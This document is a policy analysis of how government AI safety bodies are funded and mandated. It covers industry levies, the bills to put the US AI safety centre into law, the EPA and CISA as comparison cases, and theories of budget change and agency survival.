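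Outside the administration, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the opposing view, arguing that "earnings" has to mean profits and that the judge's reading creates its own constitutional problem. But according to Banking Dive, Jackson pointed out that the transfers had continued without trouble even after the Federal Reserve's interest costs exceeded its earnings. That makes it hard to believe that the profits test had been the rule all along.

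The bureau's design protects it more against a hostile Congress than against a hostile director. The bureau gets money only when its director requests it, and the president chooses the director. A founder copying this model could reduce the risk with a law that requires an automatic transfer of a fixed sum each quarter and names gross revenue as the source, though a later Congress could still change that law.

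### A levy on frontier AI developers

New York has already passed a levy on AI developers. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the law. A developer counts as large if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers that do not pay may not operate a frontier model in the state. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that registration and payments begin on 1 January 2027.

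The money will support a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. An office that mainly reads companies' filings could be cheap to run. If it had ten staff costing $300,000 each a year, including overheads, and five companies split the cost equally, each company would pay $600,000 a year.

The federal proposals vary much more in what the fees would cover. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would charge large developers only for running a register of them, so the fees would not pay for testing. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, and it has not become law. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would manage federal testing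 and fund itself through charter fees. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this is a framework rather than an introduced bill, and that it does not define an "AI company", so the number of companies that would pay is still unknown.

Most definitions would cover only a few firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. The table compares four ways that five invented firms could split the bill for an AI safety body with a yearly budget of $100 million, ten times what Congress gave the US centre for 2026.

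| Firm | AI revenue | Group revenue | Models tested | Equal shares | By AI revenue | By group revenue | By models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, AI company | $40bn | $40bn | 6 | $20m | $40m | $5.7m | $30m |
| B, AI company | $30bn | $30bn | 5 | $20m | $30m | $4.3m | $25m |
| C, conglomerate | $20bn | $400bn | 5 | $20m | $20m | $57.1m | $25m |
| D, conglomerate | $8bn | $228bn | 3 | $20m | $8m | $32.6m | $15m |
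| E, new entrant | $2bn | $2bn | 1 | $20m | $2m | $0.3m | $5m |

These firms could easily afford the total, which is 0.1% of their combined AI revenue. How it is divided matters more, because equal shares would take 1% of firm E's revenue and only 0.05% of firm A's. Equal shares would be harder still on a company just large enough to be covered. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal regulation, would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and pass a computing threshold. For a company spending that minimum, an equal share would be a fifth of its training budget.

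Dividing the bill by group revenue would make the two conglomerates pay 90% of it, although they earn 28% of the AI revenue. A similar dispute could arise in New York, because the subsection that creates its levy does not say what the shares should be proportional to. Charging for each model tested would give developers a reason to submit fewer models, or to present a new model as a minor update. If testing is voluntary, they could avoid the charge by not taking part. A yearly charge based on AI revenue would avoid most of these problems, although conglomerates would have to separate their AI revenue from the rest, and the regulator would have to check the split.

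With only five payers, each one matters to the budget. If one of five equal payers left the market, the other four would each have to pay 25% more, whereas the closure of one nuclear reactor raises the fees for the rest by about 1%. If the budget were divided by AI revenue, a legal dispute with firm A could delay 40% of the year's money. The FDA's rules set a target reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of spending, or 19% to 27% of a year. That would roughly cover the loss of one equal payer for a year, but covering firm A's share would take about 21 weeks of spending.

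Companies that fund a regulator also need a reason to want it to work well. Drug companies and reactor builders cannot go ahead without approval, so a slow, understaffed regulator costs them money. Most AI safety bodies have no power to withhold approval. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a federal framework in which the US centre would have to test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under those rules, a firm would pay less and face less scrutiny if the centre stayed small, so the industry would have little reason to defend the levy when it came up for renewal. Jayapal's plan would require approval for high-risk systems. Developers would then have more reason to want enough testers, but they might also press for faster approvals, as drug companies have done.

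Some politicians, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, want a much larger share of the industry's money for other purposes. Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies payable in shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. A revenue-based levy creates a milder form of this conflict, because the regulator receives less money if its decisions slow the industry's growth. Setting the budget first and then dividing it among the firms, as the NRC does, avoids this problem.

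A levy would also miss the developers of some of the models that most need testing. Some of the foreign developers whose systems the US centre assesses may have no American business to charge, and other developers fall below the revenue threshold. Developers that do pay could reasonably object to funding tests of their competitors' products, so those tests would need tax money.

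## Writing the mandate, and how it can be changed later

Even when a body's funding is secure, what it does with the money depends on its mandate. Ministers or managers can change much of a mandate without repealing anything. A founder can make some of these changes harder, but usually has to give up some speed, flexibility or votes to do so.

### The founder's choices

An executive decision is the fastest way to create a body. The UK institute opened a week after the prime minister announced it in October 2023, while members of Congress have been trying since 2024 to put the US centre into law. But such bodies tend to be easier to control. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) compared 425 US agencies created between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were less insulated from the president than those created by statute.

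A broad remit lets a body adapt as the technology changes, but it also lets a new director change the priorities. H.R. 9363, the main House bill to put the US centre into law, has this weakness. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the centre measure risks from AI, help companies and agencies share information about them, and support American leadership in AI. A director who assigned nearly all the staff to supporting American leadership would probably still be within the law.

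The bill deals better with technical change. It would require a definition of the AI systems the centre covers to be published within 180 days. The director could then update the definition, so Congress would not have to amend the law each time a technical threshold went out of date.

A small body inside a larger one can use the larger body's lawyers, recruiters and computers. Suppose a separate body needed 15 support staff at $200,000 a year each. They would cost $3 million a year, which is 30% of a $10 million budget but only 3% of a $100 million one. So independence makes more sense for a body that is already well funded.

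The host department's purpose also matters. The US centre sits in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that could conflict with safety. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have therefore considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. But a department that wants to use AI itself, as the military does, would also have a conflict.

The last choice is whether the body can give orders. Companies share more with a body that cannot punish them, and H.R. 9363 offers them strong reassurance. It gives the director no regulatory power, and it would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave the centre to regulate the related activity. If the centre found a serious danger in a model, a regulator might therefore have to establish the same facts from other evidence.

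### Changing a mandate without repealing it

The table lists six ways to change what a body does while leaving its founding document in force. For each one, the last column gives a clause that would make the change harder.

| Change | Who can usually make it | A clause that would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| New name | The minister or the host department | Fix the name in statute |
| New priorities | The minister or the body's director | Require a minimum number of evaluations, or a minimum share of the budget for them |
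| New reporting line | The head of government or the host department | Name the official to whom the director reports |
| New leader | Whoever appoints the director | Set a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal |
| Control of publication | The host department | Require publication within a set time, with exceptions for security |
| Extra duties | The legislature or the minister | Delay each new duty until there is a staffing estimate and money to match |

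A new name changes little legally, but it can influence who applies for jobs and which problems outsiders bring to the body. It can also signal a change of priorities, as when British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the UK institute's name. H.R. 9363 would rename the US centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023.

A new reporting line can increase a body's influence while reducing its independence. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the US centre would answer to two White House officials. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. That may be true, but staff who answer to decision-makers may find it harder to tell them that a model is unsafe.

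Fixed terms may protect American directors less than founders expect. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director at will. A duty to publish reports may be more durable, because outsiders can see when a report is late even after the director is replaced.

Extra duties are hard to object to because they look like a sign of confidence in the body. But if a body with 50 staff takes on a task that needs 15 of them, it has 30% fewer people for its original work, even though its budget and headcount stay the same.

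### Why designs are compromises

A founder who knew all this might still fail to get the protective clauses into law, for reasons the political scientist Terry Moe gave in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Moe argued that the people who design a public agency are rarely trying only to make it effective. Its supporters know that their opponents may one day run it, so they write detailed duties and deadlines into the law, which restrict the agency as well as hostile successors. Opponents who lack the votes to block the agency can still demand features that weaken it, such as slow procedures or divided responsibilities. Presidents want agencies they can direct.

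One of Moe's cases was the 1970 US workplace safety law. Unions wanted the Labor Department to write and enforce the rules, and Congress agreed. But business groups distrusted that department, and Congress gave appeals to a separate commission and research to the health department.

Several parts of H.R. 9363 fit Moe's account. The centre would have no regulatory power, could hire only 15 experts on special terms, and would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. Each limit could have made the bill acceptable to someone who would otherwise have opposed it. But legislators might also include an expiry date simply because a law about a fast-changing technology will probably need revision within five years.

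### Whether a law keeps a body alive

Two well-known studies of American agencies seem to give opposite answers about how long public bodies last. Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), found that 148 of the 175 organisations he identified inside US executive departments in 1923 (85%) still existed in 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), studied agencies created after 1946 and found that 62% had ended by 1997.

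These figures cover different lengths of time, so yearly rates are easier to compare. Kaufman's figure implies that about 0.3% of the organisations ended each year. Lewis's implies about 4.7% a year, if the government created new agencies at an even pace and the risk was the same at every age. A body would have a 97% chance of lasting ten years at Kaufman's rate and a 63% chance at Lewis's.

Most of the difference probably comes from which agencies each counted. Kaufman began with organisations that had already survived until 1923, some of them for many decades. An agency created in 1933 and closed in 1943 would not appear in his comparison. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his figures include those that closed early. Kaufman also counted an organisation as surviving even if its name, department and duties changed, as long as it remained a distinct unit.

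Lewis's rate is the better guide for AI safety bodies, which are young and closely associated with the governments that founded them. He found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he also found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. This suggests that legal protection helps, although Congress may give the most protection to agencies that already have broad support and would have lasted anyway.

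Survival is also a low standard. By Kaufman's definition, the US centre has survived every change since 2023. In the next two cases, agencies kept their statutes while the gap between their duties and their resources grew.

### The 2016 chemicals law

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It used the law to limit or ban only five existing chemicals in 40 years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA’s Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020).

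In 2016 Congress passed a bipartisan reform that greatly widened the EPA's duties. The agency now had to choose existing chemicals for review, evaluate their risks and manage the risks it found, with a deadline at each stage. It started with ten chemicals. It also had to decide whether each new chemical was safe before a company could manufacture it. Previously, a company could usually go ahead if the EPA did not object in time.

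The staff did not grow to match. By 2019, officials who evaluated and managed risks were telling the GAO they were worried about capacity, according to JD Supra's *GAO Reviews EPA's IRIS Assessment*. In 2020, the inspector general warned that poor planning put the deadlines at risk.

The warnings proved right. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reported that the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its new-chemical reviews on time between 2017 and 2022. The EPA defined the scope of each of its first ten existing-chemical reviews on time, but GAO found that it missed all but one of the later deadlines.

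| Duty added in 2016 | Staffing problem | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate existing chemicals and manage their risks by set deadlines | Risk assessors and managers worried about capacity; EPA had trouble recruiting | Scoping done on time, then all but one deadline missed |
| Decide on the safety of each new chemical before manufacture | New staff needed at least three to six months of hiring and training | Typically less than 10% of reviews on time |

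Among the causes, the EPA's auditors emphasised gaps in workforce planning. The EPA, replying to a later inspector general's report, blamed a lack of funding under the previous administration, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. Both explanations could be right, because an agency that has not worked out how many people a law requires will struggle to persuade Congress to pay for them.

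The reform brought some new money by letting the EPA charge chemical companies for part of its costs. These fees pay for about a quarter of the programme that reviews new chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). But the power to charge them was due to expire on 30 September 2026, while the EPA's duties were permanent. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the EPA was falling further behind its deadlines and that congressional committees were also considering cutting its appropriation.

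House and Senate drafts would each have renewed the fees for about ten years, according to Legis1. Congress instead put off the decision until after the midterm elections. A stopgap law that the president signed on 2 September extended the fee power only to 11 December 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). On 5 December, the EPA was six days from losing that power unless Congress extended it again.

The renewal also reopens negotiation over the mandate. In *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026*, the Environmental Law Institute (2026) observed that a bill to renew the fees was an opportunity to change the rest of the chemicals law. The industry and its critics both broadly supported adequate funding, but each could try to attach other demands to the bill. A founder who wants a stable mandate should be wary of letting the funding expire before the duties do.

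### CISA and its "core mission"

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created by statute in 2018, helps protect federal networks and infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Like the EPA, it kept its legal duties while its capacity to carry them out fell behind, but in CISA's case the administration wanted the agency to do less.

In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million for fiscal year 2027. It presented the cut as a return to the agency's "core mission" of defending federal networks and infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found the same sentence about the core mission in the previous year's budget summary, and noted that the new proposal would abolish some offices that CISA had already closed.

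The administration's main complaint was that CISA had worked on censorship instead of security. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that other critics have argued more mildly that the agency strayed beyond its core work. Under the previous administration, CISA denied ever having a censorship programme. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said it was spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023. If so, that work could account for only 0.3% of a $707 million cut.

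Most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* lists election security, bombing prevention, chemical security and international affairs among the activities that would receive nothing. The administration argued that state and local bodies could do some of this work, or already did. It is reasonable to check whether that is true of each programme, but this argument is separate from the one about censorship.

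The size of the cut depends on the starting point. It was about $361 million in the budget's appendix and a net $385 million, to $2.49 billion, in CISA's own budget documents. The $707 million figure may be the cut to existing programmes, before the administration added work it wanted to transfer from another office. The comparison also used the funding level in a stopgap law, because Congress had not yet passed the department's 2026 budget. That budget eventually gave CISA about $2.6 billion, only about $110 million more than the request, although the transferred work makes even this comparison imperfect.

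The staffing proposal would cut CISA by 867 positions, or 23%, to 2,865. The agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk.

Congress resisted some of these cuts. The administration sought to cut about $491 million for 2026, and the final budget was almost $300 million below the 2025 level, according to SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation*. Lawmakers also directed CISA to keep enough staff for its statutory missions, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). However, they put this direction in an explanatory statement, which is weaker than the act itself. At a hearing in November, senators heard that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025.

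For 2027, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.4 billion for CISA, which Democrats called a cut of $250 million, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. The Senate's proposal is about $2.68 billion, with more than $60 million for hiring in critical positions and at least ten regional offices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

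CISA's defenders have been able to cite its statute, and Congress has softened the cuts, but the statute did not stop the administration from closing offices and reducing staff first. The phrase "core mission" is not much help in judging such a cut, because the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* used almost the same words to describe $100 million that the committee moved to sustain the agency. It is more useful to ask which statutory duties fall outside the supposed core and who will perform them after the cut.

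### The bills to put the US centre into law

Both chambers of Congress considered giving the US centre a statutory basis in 2024. The House Science Committee approved a bill that September with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to its *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee approved another by voice vote, but neither bill became law.

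Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within NIST and appoint a director. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would be a gain for a centre that had only a marginal role in the government's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026.

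The bill's text only partly supports Transformer's conclusion that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence. An administration could no longer abolish the centre by executive decision, but the bill gives the director no fixed term, so a commerce secretary could still replace a director after a few days. Publishing evaluations would be optional. So would the study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which Transformer says the bill "calls for", because the bill provides only that the secretary "may" conduct it.

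The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's 2026 appropriation, but would not itself provide the money. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the centre's legal basis would end in January 2032, eight months before the last authorised year ended.

Obernolte wanted to raise the figure from $20 million to $100 million, and reports differ on what happened. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment in committee, called $20 million "insufficient", then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same account. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that a House rule capping new funding at $20 million stopped such amendments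 before anyone formally introduced them.

Roll Call's account is more convincing, since it quotes what members said at the meeting. But the House rule may still have been the reason for the withdrawal. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", which would make sense if a larger sum risked breaking the rule. Obernolte's explanation is also incomplete, because he told a hearing in July that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year.

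The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, which Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced in February 2026, is broader. According to MeriTalk, it would establish the centre in law, expand federal powers to hire AI experts, and create prize competitions and public datasets. A broad bill can attract more supporters, but it also makes the centre compete with more programmes for money.

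The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, offers the weakest guarantee. It would require NIST to establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and would authorise $10 million for 2027 and no sum for later years. The bill would also let staff and outside researchers confidentially report breaches of scientific integrity, a protection that other founders could copy.

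The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI developers. In exchange, it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. This is the kind of bargain that Moe described. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because of the override. In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

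Later proposals would make the Commerce Department a regulator. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the department write rules for powerful models. Developers would have to submit these models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. Because the NSA would do the testing, the US centre could lose much of its purpose without any change to its own mandate.

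The strength of that duty would also depend on staff, because a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. A team able to review two models at once could finish about 24 a year at 30 days each, or 12 if every review needed the extension. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argued that a requirement in another proposed framework would have real force only if the US centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

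Anthropic's draft bill would also rely on the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any listed type of imminent risk to the department, which could then ask a federal judge to block the model. The department would need its own experts to judge such a report and defend its conclusions in court.

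| Proposal | What it would fix in law | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The centre's existence, its place in NIST and its director's access to the White House | Yearly money up to $20m, publication, the director's tenure, and renewal after five years |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The centre's existence and wider powers to hire experts | Yearly money |
| American Leadership in AI Act | A centre if money is available, and a way to report breaches of scientific integrity | Whether the centre opens at all, yearly money, and renewal after six years |
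| Great American AI Act (draft) | A centre outside NIST that licenses auditors | Yearly money up to $100m, and whether developers follow the auditors' advice |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department rules and NSA reviews before release | Money for enough reviewers to meet the deadlines |
| Anthropic's draft | Reports to the Commerce Department and a route to court | Money for staff to assess the reports and bring cases |

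None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026. Saxena found in September that 11 AI bills had passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill would normally need President Trump's signature, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

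## The yearly budget round and the pull of public attention

Congress would still decide the US centre's budget every year, even if one of the bills to put the centre into law passed. For most public bodies, the best forecast of next year's budget is this year's, give or take a few per cent. Large jumps also happen, often after the public becomes alarmed about a problem. Governments founded the first AI safety bodies during such a surge of attention. Political scientists disagree about what usually happens to a body after the surge passes.

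### Why most budgets change slowly

Ministers and legislators have no time to reconsider every programme from scratch each year, so they usually accept last year's amount as a base and argue about what to add or remove. This is called incremental budgeting. In the United States, stopgap funding laws reinforce it by mostly repeating last year's amounts.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, described the habit with simple equations. The most basic pair is:

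- request this year = *b* × last year's grant
- grant this year = *a* × this year's request

The multipliers *a* and *b* differ between agencies but stay much the same from year to year. Each equation also has a random term for unusual circumstances. Suppose an agency with $10 million asks for 25% more (*b* = 1.25) and Congress grants 88% of the request (*a* = 0.88). The agency gets $11 million. Its next request builds on that $11 million, so if both multipliers stay the same, its budget keeps growing by 10% a year.

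Davis and colleagues compared their equations with the requests and appropriations of more than half of the US government's non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963 and found a close fit. That fit may be weaker evidence than it seems, because John Wanat showed in *Bases of Budgetary Incrementalism* (1974) that random numbers within plausible limits could produce similarly strong correlations.

Stable totals can also hide large changes inside an agency. Natchez and Bupp, in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* (1973), found that funding for individual programmes at the Atomic Energy Commission rose and fell sharply while the commission's overall budget looked steady. The US centre is a small item inside NIST's research account, so its funding could also change sharply while the account's total stays steady.

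Even an agency's total budget sometimes changes in ways that no one could predict from steady multipliers. NIST's 2026 budget rose by roughly 27% although the administration had asked for a deep cut.

Slow growth is a bigger problem for a body that starts small. A budget of $10 million that grows 10% a year takes about 24 years to reach $100 million, the amount Representative Obernolte thought the US centre would need. With inflation at 2%, reaching $100 million in today's prices would take about 30 years.

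| Yearly growth in cash | Years to grow from $10m to $100m |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47.2 |
| 10% | 24.2 |
| 20% | 12.6 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 |

However, because the centre's budget is small, even a large proportional increase would cost little. Raising it from $10 million to $100 million in one year would take $90 million, or about 7.5% of the account that pays for it. Congress could afford this, but its members would need a reason to depart so far from last year's figure.

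### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Public alarm can provide that reason, but it may not last. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), argued that Americans' attention to most major domestic problems passes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but most people take little notice. Conditions are often worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
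2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians claim that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually attracting attention.
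5. **Post-problem.** Interest is low, with occasional revivals. But any new bodies and programmes that governments created along the way "almost always persist".

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs left unclear whether a government founds the new body before or after people realise the cost. The order makes a large difference, because a body founded first already has staff and supporters who can defend it when the costs become obvious.

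Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurts a minority much more than everyone else, comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is not exciting in itself. AI fits this description only partly. Developers and users benefit from the technology, but many of the harms that safety bodies study have not happened, so no identifiable minority is suffering from them yet. New models and incidents also keep the subject in the news, which might make attention last longer than Downs would predict.

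Downs based his theory on his impressions of environmental policy, without measuring attention systematically. Peters and Hogwood tested it by counting 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental policy was at one extreme, with 67% of its organisational changes in the 1970s. Natural resources had two busy periods, with 26% of its changes in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s.

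Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with Gallup polls about the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in another four, government activity peaked a decade later. This fits the idea that governments respond to public concern, although counting by decade is too coarse to show how quickly they respond.

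The same study gives weaker support to Downs's claim that problems keep getting more attention after the peak than they did before it. Peters and Hogwood found that activity in five policy areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. But their decades differ in length, with the "1930s" covering less than seven years and the "1970s" running to mid-1982. Adjusting for this reverses the result for transportation, one of the five areas, which had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and 1.8 after it.

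The study's tables add up to 786 new organisations and 973 replacements of existing ones, which leaves 312 closures without a replacement. At least over those 50 years, a public body was therefore about three times as likely to be replaced as to close without a replacement.

Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded during the 1960s War on Poverty, as an example of a body that had outlived public interest in its problem, poverty. Less than three years after his article appeared, the government replaced the office with the Community Services Administration, which closed in 1981. Some of the office's programmes, including the preschool programme Head Start, survived in other departments.

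Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review later studies that tested Downs's ideas. One objection is that he neglected how new institutions can keep attention on a problem. An AI safety body that publishes worrying test results, for example, might help cause the next surge in public attention.

### Bernstein's life cycle of regulators

A body can keep its money and still become less effective, according to the political scientist Marver Bernstein. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he argued that American regulatory commissions, such as the one Congress set up for the railways in 1887, tend to go through four phases.

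During gestation, which can last 20 years or more, reformers campaign for a law and usually have to accept a vague compromise. In its youth, the new commission is keen to act but inexperienced, and it faces companies with far more expertise. Its supporters assume the law has solved the problem and turn to other things. In maturity, the commission deals mainly with the companies it regulates, so it avoids conflict with them and comes to share their view of what is reasonable. In old age, it mostly protects the industry, until a scandal or an emergency leads to reform.

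Weingast (1978) tested this life-cycle theory against the budgets of several agencies and tentatively rejected it, because groups other than the regulated companies had influenced how much Congress gave the agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Board is one counterexample. It had controlled American air fares and routes since the 1930s, and by Bernstein's account it should have been protecting the airlines. In the late 1970s its leaders instead pushed for more competition, although most large airlines had opposed this, and Congress abolished the board a few years later.

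The theory applies only loosely to the UK institute and the US centre, which are not regulators. But they rely on companies for access to models, which could bring them close to the industry while they are still young. Checking whether a body still publishes findings that embarrass the companies it tests would help detect this, whereas looking at its budget would not.

### Punctuated equilibrium

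*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes American policy as stable for long periods but open to sudden, dramatic change. Their theory is called punctuated equilibrium. Most of the time, a small group of officials, legislators and lobbyists handles an issue with little public attention. If someone proposes a large change, the others resist it and policy returns to roughly where it was, a process known as negative feedback.

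Governments can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so pressure can build up on the ones they neglect. When one of these reaches the top of the agenda, new people get involved, and each change encourages others. This positive feedback can create new institutions or destroy old ones.

The best-known evidence comes from budgets. In *Policy Punctuations* (1998), Jones, Baumgartner and True collected inflation-adjusted figures for categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 1995. Compared with a bell curve, more of the yearly changes were tiny or very large, and fewer were moderate. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, found the same pattern in several other countries.

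If yearly budget changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a change would differ from the average by more than 40 points only about once in 16,000 yearly decisions. A government with 60 spending categories would see a change that large about once every 260 years, but in practice such changes are much more common.

The shape alone does not prove that attention causes the jumps. A mix of steady and volatile programmes would produce a similar shape even if the changes in each programme followed a bell curve. Percentages also exaggerate changes to small programmes. An increase from $10 million to $30 million is 200% for the US centre, but the same $20 million would add less than 2% to NIST's research account. No one can use the theory to predict when the next jump will come or whether it will be up or down.

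These theories lead to different expectations for a body founded during a surge in public attention. Under the incremental model, its budget should grow slowly from the level set during the surge. Downs would expect it to survive with less money than the problem requires, and Bernstein would worry more about its independence than its budget. Baumgartner and Jones would expect years of little change and then another jump at an unpredictable time.

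Baumgartner and Jones's account fits the budget data best, since the data include both long quiet periods and large jumps. Natural resources also had two peaks 40 years apart, which a single cycle of rise and decline doesn't easily explain. The AI safety bodies are too young for a proper test, but the UK institute's October 2026 increase came three years after its founding, so at least one government was willing to pay for a second expansion.

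### How the 2027 round delayed new money

Timing can stop a body from getting a budget increase that most politicians support. The US budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is an example.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | The House passes a stopgap law to run until 4 December |
| 1 September | The House clears a revised version, to run until 11 December |
| 2 September | President Trump signs it |
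| 1 October | Fiscal 2027 begins, mostly at 2026 funding levels |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| 12 November | The Senate's appropriations chair releases the bill that covers NIST |
| 3 December | The Senate's majority leader starts the process for another stopgap |
| 11 December | The current stopgap expires |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress convenes |

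The House had aimed from the start to push the funding dispute past the midterm elections, according to the headline of CBS News' *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections* (2026). By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual funding bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expected the Senate's texts to serve mainly as a basis for negotiation and saw almost no chance of a vote on them unchanged.

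Republicans would lose both chambers in January, so they had an incentive to finish as much as possible before then. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, preferred a short extension that would leave the decisions to the new Democratic majority. But Akin noted that Democrats would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president. Democrats might therefore reopen the figures but could not set them alone.

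By 2 December, negotiators were moving towards a funding extension into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. The main obstacle was a Democratic demand, unrelated to AI, to restrict spending on the war with Iran. The next day John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a vote and said the text might come out over the weekend, as Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. On 5 December the budget round was unfinished, with six days of funding left.

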